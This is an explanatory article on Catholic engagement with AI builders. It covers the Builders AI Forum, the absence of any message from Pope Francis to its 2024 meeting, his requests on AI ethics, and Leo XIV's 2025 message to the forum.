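# Pope Francis and the 2024 Builders AI Forum in Rome

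## Did Pope Francis send a message to the 2024 Builders AI Forum?

The public record contains no message from Pope Francis to the 2024 Builders AI Forum (BAIF). The forum is a yearly meeting in Rome of people who build, fund or study artificial intelligence for the Catholic Church's mission. It first met on 24 and 25 October 2024, about six months before Francis died. The papal message to the forum came from his successor, Leo XIV, who wrote to the November 2025 meeting. The Holy See Press Office published the text as *Message of the Holy Father to participants in the “Builders AI Forum 2025”* (2025).

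A papal message here means a written text that a pope sends to a meeting he does not attend. Someone usually reads it aloud there, and the Vatican publishes it. The Vatican also keeps lists of what it publishes, which provide a limited way to check whether Francis sent one.

### The forum and the people behind it

According to Elhabbal's *New CEO of Catholic AI group*, Matthew Harvey Sanders founded the forum in October 2024. Sanders also runs Longbeard, a technology company that works for Catholic organisations and built Magisterium AI, a chatbot that answers questions about Catholic teaching.

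On 18 April 2024, six months before the first forum, Sanders demonstrated the chatbot at a conference at the Pontifical Oriental Institute, a Jesuit-run school in Rome for the study of Eastern Christianity. Catholic News Service's *Catholic chat bot* reported that the chatbot drew on more than 5,700 documents of official Church teaching and over 2,300 works of theology and philosophy, and that it linked each answer to its sources so that users could check them. It also made mistakes. When asked whether a priest may bless people in a same-sex relationship, for example, it answered "no", although recent Vatican guidance let priests judge when such a blessing was fitting. Sanders told the news service that anyone who found an answer imperfect should talk to a human being.

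On its website, the Builders AI Forum describes its aim as a "community of practice" that supports research and development of AI products for the Church's mission. It hopes to bring together chief executives, chief technology officers, venture capitalists, angel investors (individuals who put their own money into young companies) and prominent AI researchers. The list doesn't include bishops or theologians, though church officials and ethicists attended the first meeting.

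The Pontifical Gregorian University, the Jesuits' main university in Rome, hosts the forum. Sanders chose the participants for the 2025 meeting with David Nazar, the Jesuit who directs the order's three academic institutions in the city, according to Boston College's *Builders Artificial Intelligence Forum*. Catholic News Agency (2025) reported that Longbeard sponsored that meeting. Sanders founded the company, which sells the sort of product the forum exists to encourage. He described the forum's goal more broadly in Rome Reports' *Building AI and bringing back reality?* (2025), saying it was "not to build one thing, but to launch a thousand ships".

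### The October 2024 meeting

The first forum took place at the Casina Pio IV, a sixteenth-century villa in the Vatican Gardens that is the seat of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences. Most of what is known about the talks comes from Justin McLellan's report for Catholic News Service.

Max Tegmark asked the most of the Church. He teaches at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce existential risks from advanced technology. He wanted the Church to advocate a pause on further work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence until somebody worked out how to control such systems or align them (make them reliably do what people want). The news service defines AGI as AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across many tasks, and superintelligence would go well beyond that. At present, Tegmark said,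 "we have no idea how to keep things like that under control".

Tegmark's precedent was human cloning. There was a great deal of money to be made from it, but the Catholic Church opposed it, and today, according to Tegmark, it is illegal everywhere and nobody has a problem with that. This account is a little too simple. The United States had no federal law against cloning a person when he spoke, and many governments and scientists who were not following the Church also opposed cloning, so it is hard to say how much the Church's opposition mattered. There was also no sizable cloning industry to fight a ban, whereas the AI industry is very large. The example does support a more modest claim, that countries can reject a technology on moral grounds even when there is money in it.

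The Future of Life Institute's *Perspectives of Traditional Religions on Positive AI Futures* reports that Tegmark asked the Church to draw a clear line between AI tools that can help humanity and the pursuit of a "digital god" that people could lose control of. A chatbot that answers questions about the catechism is presumably one of the helpful tools, so most of the builders in the room could have agreed with Tegmark's call for a pause and continued their own work.

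Taylor Black, director of AI and venture ecosystems at Microsoft, had a different reason for wanting the Church involved. Black said few people in the technology industry think about persons "in a holistic sort of way" because they assume that much of what makes someone a person is outside their field. Working on AI forces them to consider what a person is. Black called this a "fantastic opportunity" for the Church, which he described as the only place that really understands the person. A secular philosopher would dispute the word "only", but engineers who now need an account of what a human being is could still start with people who have worked on one for centuries.

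Anthony Granado, associate general secretary of the US bishops' conference, was more worried about work. He argued that AI could harm human dignity by replacing large parts of the workforce and leaving those workers with nothing to fall back on. He told the news service that AI "should supplement what humans do, it should not replace humans", and the bishops' conference was looking at ways to limit the effect on jobs. The report cites a 2023 Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could replace the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs while raising the annual value of goods and services produced worldwide by 7%. Granado still wanted the Church to engage with AI, which he thought could be a "great tool" for catechesis, the teaching of the faith.

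The Dominican priest Eric Solobir (usually spelled Salobir), who chairs the executive committee of the Human Technology Foundation, found people in the technology industry consequentialist. He said they judge an action by its results and are so drawn to long-term gains that they overlook the immediate harm a decision does. He had also noticed that when he raised ethics with technology leaders, they tended to ask whether a thing was legal. These are separate complaints, since weighing consequences already goes beyond checking the law. His remedy for both was to add "some drops" of virtue ethics, the tradition that asks what sort of person an action makes you and whether it helps people to flourish. He also wanted the Church to work with companies on aligning profit with ethics.

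The Catholic News Service report mentions a forum on AI development and a conference on ethical AI but doesn't name the meeting. Other sources identify it as the Builders AI Forum. Notes to a podcast interview with Sanders on Christendom.app announced the Builders Artificial Intelligence Forum for Rome on 24 and 25 October 2024, the dates in the news report. The forum's website gives the Casina Pio IV as the venue. An entry from the Future of Life Institute confirms this, placing Tegmark on a panel at the Builders AI Forum on those two days, at the academy in the Vatican. The sources differ on the host. The institute names the academy, while the forum names the Gregorian. Perhaps the university organised the event and the academy lent the building.

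Later accounts differ on whether this meeting counts as the first. Elhabbal dates the forum's founding to October 2024 but, in the same article, calls the November 2025 gathering its "first major conference". Philip Larrey, a priest and philosophy professor who moderated a workshop in 2025, told Boston College that the forum was meeting for the second time, after a successful meeting at the academy the year before. Elhabbal may have used "major" to refer to size. The 2025 forum drew some 200 people from about 160 organisations, but neither Catholic News Service nor the Future of Life Institute gives a head count for 2024. Rome Reports also describes 2025 as the second year running but places both meetings at the Gregorian, which cannot be right for 2024 because a news report that year came from inside the academy.

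| | 2024 forum | 2025 forum |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 24–25 October 2024 | 6–7 November 2025 |
| Venue | Casina Pio IV, seat of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, Vatican City | Pontifical Gregorian University, Rome |
| Pope at the time | Francis | Leo XIV |
| Papal message | None on the public record | From Leo XIV, dated 3 November 2025 |

Reed (2026) reported in *Fórum no Vaticano reúne gigantes da IA católica para moldar futuro* that the forum met again at the Gregorian in November 2026.

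### Looking for a message from Francis

The Holy See Press Office's English list of the messages Francis sent in 2024 has nearly seventy entries. One is a message to a gathering on AI, "AI Ethics for Peace", held in Hiroshima on 9 and 10 July. The message closest in date to the forum, from 23 October, was for a prize awarded by the pontifical academies. Others that autumn went to a sports newspaper on its centenary, the G20 summit in Rio de Janeiro and the UN climate conference in Baku.

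The forum was not too small to appear on this list, which includes Francis's message to a religious brotherhood in El Salvador for its 420th anniversary. The list also includes several texts that the Cardinal Secretary of State, the pope's chief deputy, signed for him, such as the greeting to a meeting of young people in Tallinn at the end of December. A short formal greeting to a two-day conference inside the Vatican would have fitted in easily.

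Still, these lists can be incomplete. The Arabic version of the Vatican's index, *Pontifical Messages 2024*, runs to 17 December 2024 but lacks three earlier messages that appear in the English version: one for International Literacy Day in September, one to a conference in Havana and one on the 600th anniversary of the arrival of the Roma in Spain. Either the Vatican added them late or the Arabic pages lagged behind. The English list is therefore more reliable, and in January 2026, well over a year after the forum, it still included no message to the event.

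GCatholic's *Documents and Speeches by Pope Francis*, an independent catalogue, lists 416 items from 2024, including homilies, letters, speeches, laws and messages. None of its entries for October or November is for the forum. The catalogue is also incomplete (it too lacks the Havana and Roma messages), but it includes at least one item missing from the Vatican's own page of November speeches, an address to the International Theological Commission on 28 November. If Francis did send the forum a text, both sources omitted it.

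The Vatican's *Speeches 2024 October* lists no speech by Francis to an AI meeting, though he was in Rome that week for the closing days of the Synod, a month-long assembly of bishops. On 24 October it lists an address to the college of the Apostolic Penitentiary, a Church tribunal that deals with matters of conscience. On 25 October it lists speeches to the Passionists, a religious order, and to an assembly of the diocese of Rome on inequality.

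The closest thing to a message came the following month. The Vatican's *Speeches 2024 November* lists Francis's meeting with the academic community of the Gregorian on 5 November, eleven days after the forum closed. He asked whether the university was considering the effect of artificial intelligence on teaching and research, America reported, and L'Osservatore Romano's *Education must not trample on differences* (2024) also highlighted his concern about AI's risks. But he gave this speech in person to professors and students on the university's academic feast day, and the Builders AI Forum had no part in it.

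Press coverage also suggests that Francis sent no message. The Catholic News Service report of the October meeting cites his message for the World Day of Peace and his speech to the G7 summit to show that the Vatican took AI seriously. If he had written to the meeting itself, the report would probably have mentioned it there. A year later, the same agency's *Pope Leo XIV urges Catholic technologists to spread the Gospel with AI* featured the pope's message in its headline and opening line. Leo's own text doesn't mention an earlier message either. This is weaker evidence because a pope need not mention his predecessor's letters, although Leo does cite a Vatican document on AI from Francis's time.

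None of this rules out an unpublished greeting. Francis could have sent a few lines for an official to read at the opening, or passed on a blessing through someone who was attending. The forum's playlist of 2024 videos would be a sensible place to look for one, and Sanders and Nazar would be the people to ask.

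## What did Francis ask of the people who build AI in his last years?

Between December 2023 and February 2025, Francis raised the subject of AI with heads of government, scientists, religious leaders and business executives. He wanted developers to consider ethics from the first stage of a project, to leave grave decisions about people to humans, and to answer for what their products do. He directed his largest requests, a binding treaty and a ban on autonomous weapons, to governments, partly because he doubted that developers' good intentions would be enough. He left no known message to the Catholic builders who met in October 2024.

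### The requests in order

The first text was his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024, which he addressed to a broad audience, including heads of state. Francis (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Peace*, asked for ethics to be considered from the start of research through experimentation, design, production, distribution and marketing, an approach he called "ethics by design". He also wanted people to judge a new technology by human dignity and fraternity before using it, and he urged nations to adopt a binding treaty on the development and use of AI.

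On 14 June 2024, Francis spoke about AI to the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, at their summit in southern Italy. He was the first pope to address the group, according to ABC News' *Pope Francis becomes the first pontiff to address the Group of Seven*. In *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia*, Francis (2024) asked the leaders to secure "proper human control" over the choices AI programs make and to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which can identify and strike a target without direct human involvement. He addressed developers less directly, saying that their programs must have an ethical "inspiration" and aim at the good of every human being.

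Eight days later he received scholars attending a conference on generative AI held by the Centesimus Annus foundation, a Vatican body that promotes Catholic social teaching. In *Audience with participants in the International Conference*, Francis (2024) asked them whether AI exists to meet human needs or to enrich a few technology giants. He gave them seven topics to research, including who bears responsibility for decisions made with AI, how much energy it uses and how to retrain the workers it displaces. He also quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking's warning that full artificial intelligence could end the human race, and asked, "Is this what we want?" But he didn't ask for a pause on advanced AI, either then or in his later messages to Hiroshima, Davos and Paris. Four months after the audience, Max Tegmark would urge one on the Church.

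Francis sent the Hiroshima message in July to religious leaders who had met to sign the Rome Call for AI Ethics. The Pontifical Academy for Life launched this pact in 2020, and its signatories include IBM, Microsoft and Cisco, according to Aleteia's *Pope Francis takes up AI issue again* (2025). In *Safeguarding human dignity in this new era of machines*, Francis (2024) asked the leaders to show the world that they were united in wanting a "proactive commitment" to human dignity. Most of the rest of the message repeated what he had told the G7 about human decisions and autonomous weapons. He commended the leaders' "initiative" without naming the Rome Call. He had been more explicit in the text of his G7 speech, which said he valued the pact because people who can't agree on one ranking of values may still find shared principles for settling particular dilemmas. Companies can sign up to such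 principles alongside religions, which made the Rome Call his most direct link to the industry.

The Pontifical Academy of Sciences met in September 2024, a month before its seat hosted the builders. In his text for that meeting, *Audience with the participants in the Plenary Assembly*, Francis (2024) asked people to acknowledge and prevent manipulative uses of AI to shape public opinion, steer consumers or interfere in elections. He was glad that the academy was working on proposals for regulation.

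Francis discussed AI twice more that autumn but made no request of developers either time. His encyclical *Dilexit nos*, a long teaching letter about the human heart, is dated 24 October 2024, the day the builders' forum opened. He later said that it contrasts the heart with algorithms, which people can use to mislead. In November he told academics at the Gregorian University that no algorithm could replace "poetry, irony or love", L'Osservatore Romano reported.

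Francis made his most direct request to companies in January 2025, in a message to the head of the World Economic Forum, the yearly meeting of political and business leaders in Davos. In *Message of the Holy Father to the Executive President*, Francis (2025) told governments and businesses to exercise "due diligence and vigilance" and to examine whether each application of AI, in its setting, served human dignity and the common good, the social conditions that let all people flourish. Five days after that message came out, the Vatican published *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a much longer document on artificial and human intelligence. It is mainly for people who pass on the faith, such as parents, teachers and bishops, but it covers developers' duties in more detail than any of the speeches.

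Francis sent the last of these texts to the French president, Emmanuel Macron, for the Paris AI summit, about ten weeks before he died. In *Message of the Holy Father Francis to the President*, Francis (2025) asked the summit to work for a public-interest platform on AI. He hoped every nation could then use AI for its own development and to protect its languages and cultures, and that every people would contribute to the data.

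### Written, spoken or approved

| Text | Date | Addressee | How it reached them |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Day of Peace message | For 1 January 2024 | Everyone | Written message |
| G7 speech | 14 June 2024 | Heads of government | Francis read a short version |
| Centesimus Annus address | 22 June 2024 | Scholars and experts | Francis spoke in person |
| Hiroshima message | July 2024 | Religious leaders | Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia read it aloud |
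| Academy of Sciences address | 23 September 2024 | Scientists | Text only |
| Davos message | 14 January 2025 | World Economic Forum | Cardinal Peter Turkson read it aloud |
| *Antiqua et nova* | 28 January 2025 | Chiefly those who pass on the faith | Two Vatican offices wrote it; Francis approved it |
| Paris message | 7 February 2025 | President Macron and the summit | Written message |

Francis had cancelled his appointments because of a mild flu-like illness, so the academy's scientists received only a written text, according to Catholic Review's *Prevent use of AI to influence public opinion, voting, pope says* (2024). Brussels Signal reported Turkson's reading in Davos.

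The G7 organisers limited speakers' time, so Francis read part of his speech and the full text went into the official record, according to the US bishops' conference article *World needs urgent political action to guide AI, pope tells G7*. The Vatican's Italian bulletin, *Partecipazione del Santo Padre Francesco al G7 a Borgo Egnazia* (2024), prints both versions. Francis cut a lot about how AI works and repeated for emphasis that no innovation is neutral. He also misread "technocratic paradigm" as "democratic paradigm", which the transcriber noted.

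The Vatican's offices for doctrine and for culture and education wrote *Antiqua et nova*, and their leaders signed it. Francis approved it on 14 January 2025 and ordered its publication. The ethicist Alexander Filipović describes it as a summary of what the pope and various Vatican bodies had already said. Francis may also have drawn on the note for his Davos message, which he signed the same day, since several passages match almost word for word. The two texts differ in one way that matters to builders. *Antiqua et nova* says in general terms that it is crucial to know how to evaluate AI applications, whereas Francis told governments and businesses to evaluate them. His successor, Leo XIV, later cited the note, the peace message and the G7 speech together as authoritative contributions in his May 2026 encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*.

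### Choosing and deciding

Francis insisted most strongly that decisions must stay with human beings. He based this on a distinction between choosing and deciding. A machine chooses when it picks one of several options using fixed criteria or statistical inference. A person can also decide, which takes practical judgement about what matters in the case at hand. Francis connected this with *phronesis*, the Greek philosophers' word for practical wisdom.

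Francis's own example, which he left out when he spoke at the G7, is software that helps judges decide whether a prisoner may move to home confinement. The program estimates how likely the prisoner is to commit the same crime again. It uses set categories, such as the type of offence, behaviour in prison and psychological assessments, and may also have access to the prisoner's ethnic origin, education and credit rating.

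Suppose two prisoners committed the same crime and behaved equally well in prison, but one has a poor credit rating and once failed to pay a parking fine. The program may rate that prisoner as the greater risk. The judge still signs the order, but a judge who always follows the score has in practice handed the matter to the program. In Francis's terms, the result is a choice made by a machine rather than a human decision. He also objected that people change and can surprise us, which he thought a machine could not take into account.

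The example doesn't show that judges do better without software. Judges have prejudices too, and researchers can test a program's scores on thousands of past cases, which is harder to do with a judge's hunches. But a judge can hear the prisoner's explanation, give reasons and answer for the result. A developer who took the example seriously would have to justify each category of data, and would show the judge what had raised or lowered the score.

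### Neutral tools and efficient ones

Francis's claim that technology is never neutral seems at first to conflict with another passage in the same G7 text, which makes AI sound like a neutral tool. He wrote there that the good or harm AI does will depend on its use, and pointed out that our ancestors used flint knives both to cut hides and to kill each other.

Whoever decided to include credit ratings in the prison software put some prisoners at a disadvantage, however carefully a judge later used it. How people use a technology still matters, but its design settles some questions beforehand. Francis described this in terms of power, saying that a technology enables some people to act, prevents others from acting, and reflects its makers' worldview. This is also the best argument for considering ethics from the start, because once a company has chosen a product's purpose and collected its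 data, an ethical review can do little except approve, patch or cancel it.

The claim about efficiency comes from what Francis called the technocratic paradigm, the habit of treating every problem as one that technology alone can solve. He developed the idea in his 2015 encyclical on the environment, *Laudato si'*. In the Davos message he warned that people who think this way often put efficiency above dignity and fraternity.

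*Antiqua et nova* applies the warning to work. If only output counts, workers lose value as machines improve, until employers see people mainly as a cost to cut. The Vatican answered that a person's worth comes from being created in the image of God and doesn't depend on ability, so an unconscious patient has as much worth as a brilliant engineer. Readers who don't believe in God will need another basis for this claim, though *Antiqua et nova* also appeals to human rights as common ground.

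Efficiency can be good for patients, since a faster diagnosis is usually a better one. *Antiqua et Nova* welcomed AI that could bring care to isolated people, but objected to using AI to decide who gets treatment when the decision is based mainly on economic grounds. By that standard, a hospital could use AI to shorten its waiting list, but not to drop the most expensive patients from it.

### What fell to developers and what to governments

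Francis asked more of governments than of the people who build AI. Besides the treaty and the weapons ban, he wanted laws and economic rules that would limit the monopoly power of a few companies. He told the G7 that everyone must use AI well, but that politics has to create the conditions for doing so.

Francis asked developers and their companies to build ethics into their work, evaluate what they made and accept legal responsibility for systems that manipulate people. In the peace message he extended that legal responsibility to public authorities and the organisations that deploy such systems. He also wrote there that it isn't enough to assume that designers will behave ethically, and he wanted independent bodies to examine ethical problems and protect the people whom AI affects.

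Francis wrote in the full G7 text that neither users nor programmers would completely control the good use of advanced AI, and it seems unfair to hold developers responsible for what they can't control. *Antiqua et nova* offers a partial answer. Because it is hard to trace how a large neural network reaches a result, it calls for accountability at each stage of a decision, with ultimate responsibility resting on human decision-makers. It adds that AI systems pursue goals people have given them. Developers might not foresee a particular failure, but they can answer for the goal they set and for releasing the system.

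### Could an engineer use any of this?

Much of what Francis asked is too general to build from. Nobody can test a program for ethical inspiration, and the seven topics he gave the Centesimus Annus foundation were subjects for research. Commonweal observed that news coverage of *Antiqua et nova* concentrated on oversight and regulation, although much of the note reflects at length on deeper questions about human beings. *Antiqua et nova* calls for algorithms to be trustworthy, secure, robust and transparent, but sets no thresholds. The call for transparency comes only two paragraphs after the note acknowledges that people struggle to understand how deep neural networks reach their answers.

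An engineer might also have disagreed with parts of Francis's technical account. He wrote for the G7 that generative AI searches large stores of data and repackages what it finds, without developing new analyses or concepts. A language model doesn't normally look up each answer, and the claim about new analyses has become harder to defend. His requests don't depend on that claim, though, because a system that can produce original ideas needs human oversight at least as much as one that can't.

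The complaint is weaker against several rules in *Antiqua et nova* that would change what a company builds:

- Nobody should misrepresent an AI as a person, and doing so for fraud is a grave wrong. A customer-service chatbot that claims to be human breaks this rule.
- Decisions about a patient's treatment must stay with a human being. A program may suggest a diagnosis, but it may not order the treatment.
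- People who use AI in education and research should always be open about it.
- Those who produce AI should be committed to the accuracy of what it processes and gives to the public.
- Nobody should use a person's past behaviour to deny them the chance to change, which counts against many systems that score people on their history.

The rule on accuracy applies to Longbeard's own chatbot, Magisterium AI, which links to its sources. The links are one practical way to follow the rule, though they didn't prevent the chatbot's mistake about same-sex blessings. The note acknowledges that "hallucination", in which AI produces plausible falsehoods, is difficult to prevent, so it presumably calls for serious effort rather than a guarantee.

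The rule on medical treatment is firmer but harder to apply. A hospital can easily require a doctor's signature, but the doctor may approve whatever the program recommends, much as the judge might with the prisoner's score. If the program is right more often than the doctor, overruling it could harm patients. The note leaves responsibility with the doctor in that situation but gives no guidance on when the doctor should disagree.

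## What does the papal message to the forum, by Leo XIV, say?

In *Message to Participants in the Builders AI Forum 2025*, Leo XIV (2025) told Catholic technologists that building technology can be a way to share in God's work of creation, and that their design decisions therefore carry moral weight. He asked them to make those decisions carefully and to use what they build to spread the Christian faith and help every person develop.

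Leo XIV signed the message on 3 November 2025. Catholic News Service reported that David Nazar, the Jesuit who had helped choose the participants, read it aloud at the Gregorian University on 7 November. The Vatican published it the same day. It has four paragraphs and about 350 words, so it makes its argument without much detail.

### From invention to moral discernment

Leo starts from the forum's stated purpose of supporting AI products that serve the Church's mission. He thinks this aim raises the question of "who we are becoming through the technologies we build", which concerns the builders as well as their products. Eric Salobir made a similar point at the 2024 forum when he recommended virtue ethics.

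Leo then writes that AI, like all human inventions, springs from the creative capacity God entrusted to people. Innovation can therefore be "a form of participation in the divine act of creation". The word "can" matters, because a chemist who designs a nerve agent uses the same capacity. Leo doesn't explain how to tell which inventions participate in creation this way.

Leo concludes that innovation has "an ethical and spiritual weight", and gives as a further reason that "every design choice expresses a vision of humanity". This reason doesn't depend on belief in God, since an atheist engineer could also agree that a product contains assumptions about what people need and how far to trust them. Perhaps this is why he addresses his next request to "all builders of AI", Catholic or not. He asks them to treat moral discernment (judging carefully which choice is good before acting) as a fundamental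 part of their work. He also wants their systems to reflect justice, solidarity (a commitment to others' good as well as one's own) and reverence for life. In Catholic teaching, reverence for life extends to the unborn and the dying, so a Catholic developer would probably apply it to software that advises on abortion or assisted suicide.

Esparza (2025), in *Innovation can be participating in God's creation, Pope tells AI pros*, reports a stronger version of this request, quoting Leo as wanting these values "encoded into the very logic" of what developers create. The quoted sentence doesn't appear in the Vatican's English text, which has only the word "reflect". Encoding a value is a technical task, and nobody knows how to do it reliably for something like solidarity, whereas a company could reflect solidarity by giving its product free to poor schools.

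In the third paragraph, Leo writes that the work of the forum's participants "cannot be confined to research labs or investment portfolios" and must be "profoundly ecclesial", meaning that it belongs to the Church as a whole community. He seems to mean that engineers and investors are already doing the Church's work when they build products, rather than that bishops and theologians should have a say in what companies build. In the rest of the paragraph, he writes that each participant contributes to a shared mission, whether in education, health care or storytelling, and he gives nobody the job of approving products.

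That mission includes both evangelization, or spreading the Christian faith, and the "integral development" of every person, which includes their intellectual and spiritual growth as well as their material welfare. Leo ends by entrusting the forum to Mary under her traditional title Seat of Wisdom, which is a way of asking her to pray for it.

### The two paragraphs Leo cites

Leo supports his argument with two references to the Vatican's note *Antiqua et nova*. The first is to paragraph 37, which describes science and technology in general as part of humanity's "collaboration" with God "in perfecting the visible creation", a phrase from the Catechism, the Church's official summary of its teaching. The paragraph adds that all technical achievements are ultimately gifts from God, so people must always use their abilities for the higher purpose for which God granted them. A footnote cites Albert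 the Great on scientific exploration and Hugh of St Victor on the mechanical arts as medieval examples of this attitude.

Leo keeps the idea that human inventiveness comes from God, but his wording goes further than the passage he cites. Perfecting the visible creation means improving a world that God has already made, whereas Leo's phrase, participating in the act of creation, seems to give people a share in making it. He probably didn't intend a new doctrine, since he hedges with "can be" and cites the passage with "cf.", which means "compare" and doesn't imply an exact match.

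He also leaves out the condition about a higher purpose, which would have helped distinguish the nerve agent from the vaccine. He doesn't cite paragraph 38 either, where the Vatican says that some technological advances aren't genuine human progress and that the Church opposes applications that threaten life or dignity.

Leo takes only the phrase "the dialogue between faith and reason" from paragraph 83. The Vatican wrote that paragraph to encourage Catholic universities to research AI carefully, draw out its benefits and guide it towards ethically sound uses that serve the common good. Leo applies the phrase to a gathering of engineers, investors and clergy. The connection is reasonable because a Catholic university hosted the gathering, but studying AI is a different job from selling it. A founder who has taken investors' money will find it harder than a researcher to conclude that a product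 shouldn't exist.

Leo's line about design choices most closely matches paragraph 41 of *Antiqua et Nova*, though he doesn't cite that paragraph. Drawing on Francis's G7 speech, the Vatican wrote there that technological products reflect the worldview of their developers, owners, users and regulators. Leo mentions only design, which suits an audience of builders, but an investor who insists on more daily users can shape a product as much as any engineer.

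### Evangelization and Leo's earlier messages

Leo's main addition to the Vatican note *Antiqua et nova* was to make spreading the faith a purpose of building AI. Neither of the paragraphs he cites mentions evangelization, and the Vatican doesn't ask anyone to build AI for that purpose anywhere in the note. It comes closest in paragraph 85, where it welcomes AI that helps people understand complex ideas or leads them to sound sources in their search for truth. According to Catholic News Service, Leo's message was the first time he had directly linked the technology's promise to the Church's missionary work.

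The word "promise" is important because Leo had already presented AI as a problem for mission. In his *Address to Catholic Digital Missionaries and Influencers* of 29 July 2025, Leo XIV (2025) described the spread of AI as a challenge for people who preach online. He wanted them to reflect on how authentic their witness was and how well they listened. He told them that their work was "not simply a matter of generating content", and he didn't suggest that they use AI for that work.

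On 28 October, in *Drawing New Maps of Hope*, a letter on Catholic education, Leo XIV (2025) came closer to making a case for evangelizing with AI. He recalled the Second Vatican Council's view that education forms "the very fabric of evangelization". Later in the letter he wrote that schools should avoid "any technophobia" and that AI must protect dignity, justice and work. A reader could combine these passages into such a case, but Leo didn't make it himself until he wrote to the forum six days later.

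His earlier messages on AI were more cautious. In May 2025, days after his election, he told the cardinals that AI was "another industrial revolution" that posed new challenges for dignity, justice and labour (Catholic News Agency, 2025). In June, he wrote to a Rome conference on AI ethics and corporate governance (Leo XIV, 2025, *Message to Participants in the Second Annual Conference on Artificial Intelligence*). He repeated Francis's description of AI as "above all else a tool" and added that a tool's ethical force comes largely from the intentions of the people who use it. He worried about AI's effect on children's intellectual and neurological development, and about people using it selfishly or to stir up conflict.

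The July message to a United Nations summit in Geneva, which Cardinal Pietro Parolin signed on the pope's behalf, gave more attention to developers and to rules. Leo XIV (2025), in *Message on the Occasion of the AI for Good Summit 2025*, placed responsibility first on those who develop, manage and oversee AI and then on its users, almost exactly as *Antiqua et nova* does. He called for regulatory frameworks and for coordinated local and global governance. He also wrote that AI cannot replicate moral discernment. *Antiqua et nova* had said that AI cannot "currently" do so, a qualification the Geneva message dropped. Either way, if machines can't supply the discernment, the people who build them have to, as Leo asked them to do in November.

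Leo's emphasis moved from the user in June to the designer in November, but he hadn't necessarily changed his mind. In the October letter he told educators, "The decisive point is not technology, but the use we make of it." Schools mostly choose and use AI, whereas many people at the forum make it. Leo seems to have addressed the part each group controls.

In the November forum message, Leo hopes for an AI that is "intelligent, relational and guided by love", which is hard to reconcile with his earlier statements. In June he had warned people not to confuse access to data with intelligence, and in July he wrote that AI cannot form genuine relationships. Presumably he means the love and relationships of the people who make and use the system. *Antiqua et nova* supports this reading, since it approves of AI that helps people connect with one another and denies that any AI application can feel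 empathy. But the maker of a companion chatbot could take "relational" as encouragement, and nothing in the forum message corrects that impression.

### An illustration: the homework tutor

Leo mentions algorithms for Catholic education but doesn't describe one. An invented example can show what his statement about design choices might mean in practice.

Suppose a company is building an AI tutor for Catholic secondary schools. A fifteen-year-old asks the tutor for help with an essay, due tomorrow, on whether suffering disproves the existence of a good God.

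The company could let the tutor write the student's essay. She would have something to hand in, and the company could report a satisfied user. Or the tutor could ask which argument she finds most convincing, show her a strong objection to it and leave the writing to her. This second design treats her as someone learning to reason rather than someone with a task to finish. *Antiqua et nova* favours it, and criticises many AI systems for merely providing answers when they could prompt students to find their own.

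The company also has to decide what the tutor should do if the girl writes that she no longer believes in God. It could reply only with the standard Catholic arguments. In his October letter, Leo XIV wrote that in Catholic schools doubt is "not banished, but accompanied", which suggests that the tutor should take her doubt seriously and encourage her to talk to a teacher she trusts. It could even alert her religion teacher itself. But she may not want him to know what she confided to a piece of software, and respect for her dignity is a reason not to tell him without her consent.

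The same letter warns against reducing a person to a "skills profile". An AI tutor that keeps a permanent score for each pupil's reasoning would come close to doing that. But some record of where a pupil struggles would help the tutor teach her, and *Antiqua et nova* welcomes tailored support, especially where teachers are scarce.

Leo's principle would help the company see that these are decisions about people as well as features. The company would still have to decide how to weigh the pupil's privacy against her teacher's concern. "Every" is also an exaggeration, since the choice of a database rarely expresses a vision of humanity. If the company builds its tutor on a large laboratory's language model, it also inherits many choices it didn't make and may not know about.

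### What Leo left out

Leo's message to the forum mentions neither regulation, which he had called for in July, nor weapons, which *Antiqua et nova* discusses at length. Weapons were relevant to his audience, since the registration list included representatives of Palantir, which sells software to armed forces.

Leo sets no limit on how capable AI should become, and he doesn't address a pause on the most advanced systems or existential risk. Max Tegmark had asked the Church a year earlier to support such a pause. The Vatican had written in *Antiqua et nova* that researchers' fears of an existential risk to humanity deserve serious attention, though it considered misuse by malicious people the more pressing concern.

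Leo also gives no test of compliance and names nobody to judge it. The company with the essay-writing tutor and a competitor whose tutor only asks questions could both sincerely say that they had practised moral discernment.

These omissions are partly due to the kind of text this is, since a pope greeting a friendly conference usually thanks and encourages it. Leo also pointed his readers to a much longer document that covers most of the missing subjects, and he didn't withdraw what he wrote about regulation in July by leaving it out in November. Still, he didn't say what builders should refuse to make, though even a short greeting has room for a sentence about that.

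## What has followed from the papal appeal to AI developers?

The builders who heard Leo XIV's message in November 2025 met again in Rome a year later. In between, the pope published an encyclical on AI, approved a Vatican commission on it and called for international institutions to oversee it. No public report shows an AI company changing a product or policy because of his appeal.

### The 2025 forum

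About 200 people took part in 2025, including bishops, Vatican communications officials and staff from Microsoft and Goldman Sachs. They split into six working groups, and about half joined "Building and Scaling Catholic AI", which dealt with using AI for evangelization, Catholic News Service reported. The groups probably formed on the first day, before participants heard Leo's call to spread the faith, so people seem to have arrived already wanting to build.

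Megan Garcia's story affected the participants most. Her son Sewell died by suicide after forming a romantic attachment to a chatbot. Jose Pacheco, who co-directs a manufacturing and design programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, nearly broke down as he retold it to the forum, according to Catholic News Agency's *Pope Leo XIV calls on Catholics to lead in ethical AI development* (2025). He said it showed "how much responsibility we have". Catholic companies share that responsibility. People in despair will presumably turn to a chatbot that answers questions about sin and suffering, and an accurate quotation from the catechism may not be what they need.

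Educators at the forum debated how much, if at all, children should interact with chatbots. The health care group asked what the "essential role of a human" in medicine could be as machines take over more of the work. Catholic News Agency did not report an agreed answer to either question. *Antiqua et nova* had already reserved treatment decisions for human beings, but it did not settle how much of a nurse's or doctor's other work a hospital could automate.

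Philip Larrey's workshop was about a "Catholic Turing Test". The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging whether a machine could think by whether a person conversing with it in writing could tell it from a human. Boston College reported that Larrey's group wanted a version informed by Catholic theology that would detect consciousness. Consciousness is much harder to test for, because a language model learns from enormous amounts of human writing about feelings and can describe grief convincingly whether or not it feels any. In Turing's test, the judge sees only what the machine writes. The group would also have had to decide beforehand whether any result could persuade a Catholic that a machine was conscious. Larrey described the aim as an initial framing of the problem and a search for future research.

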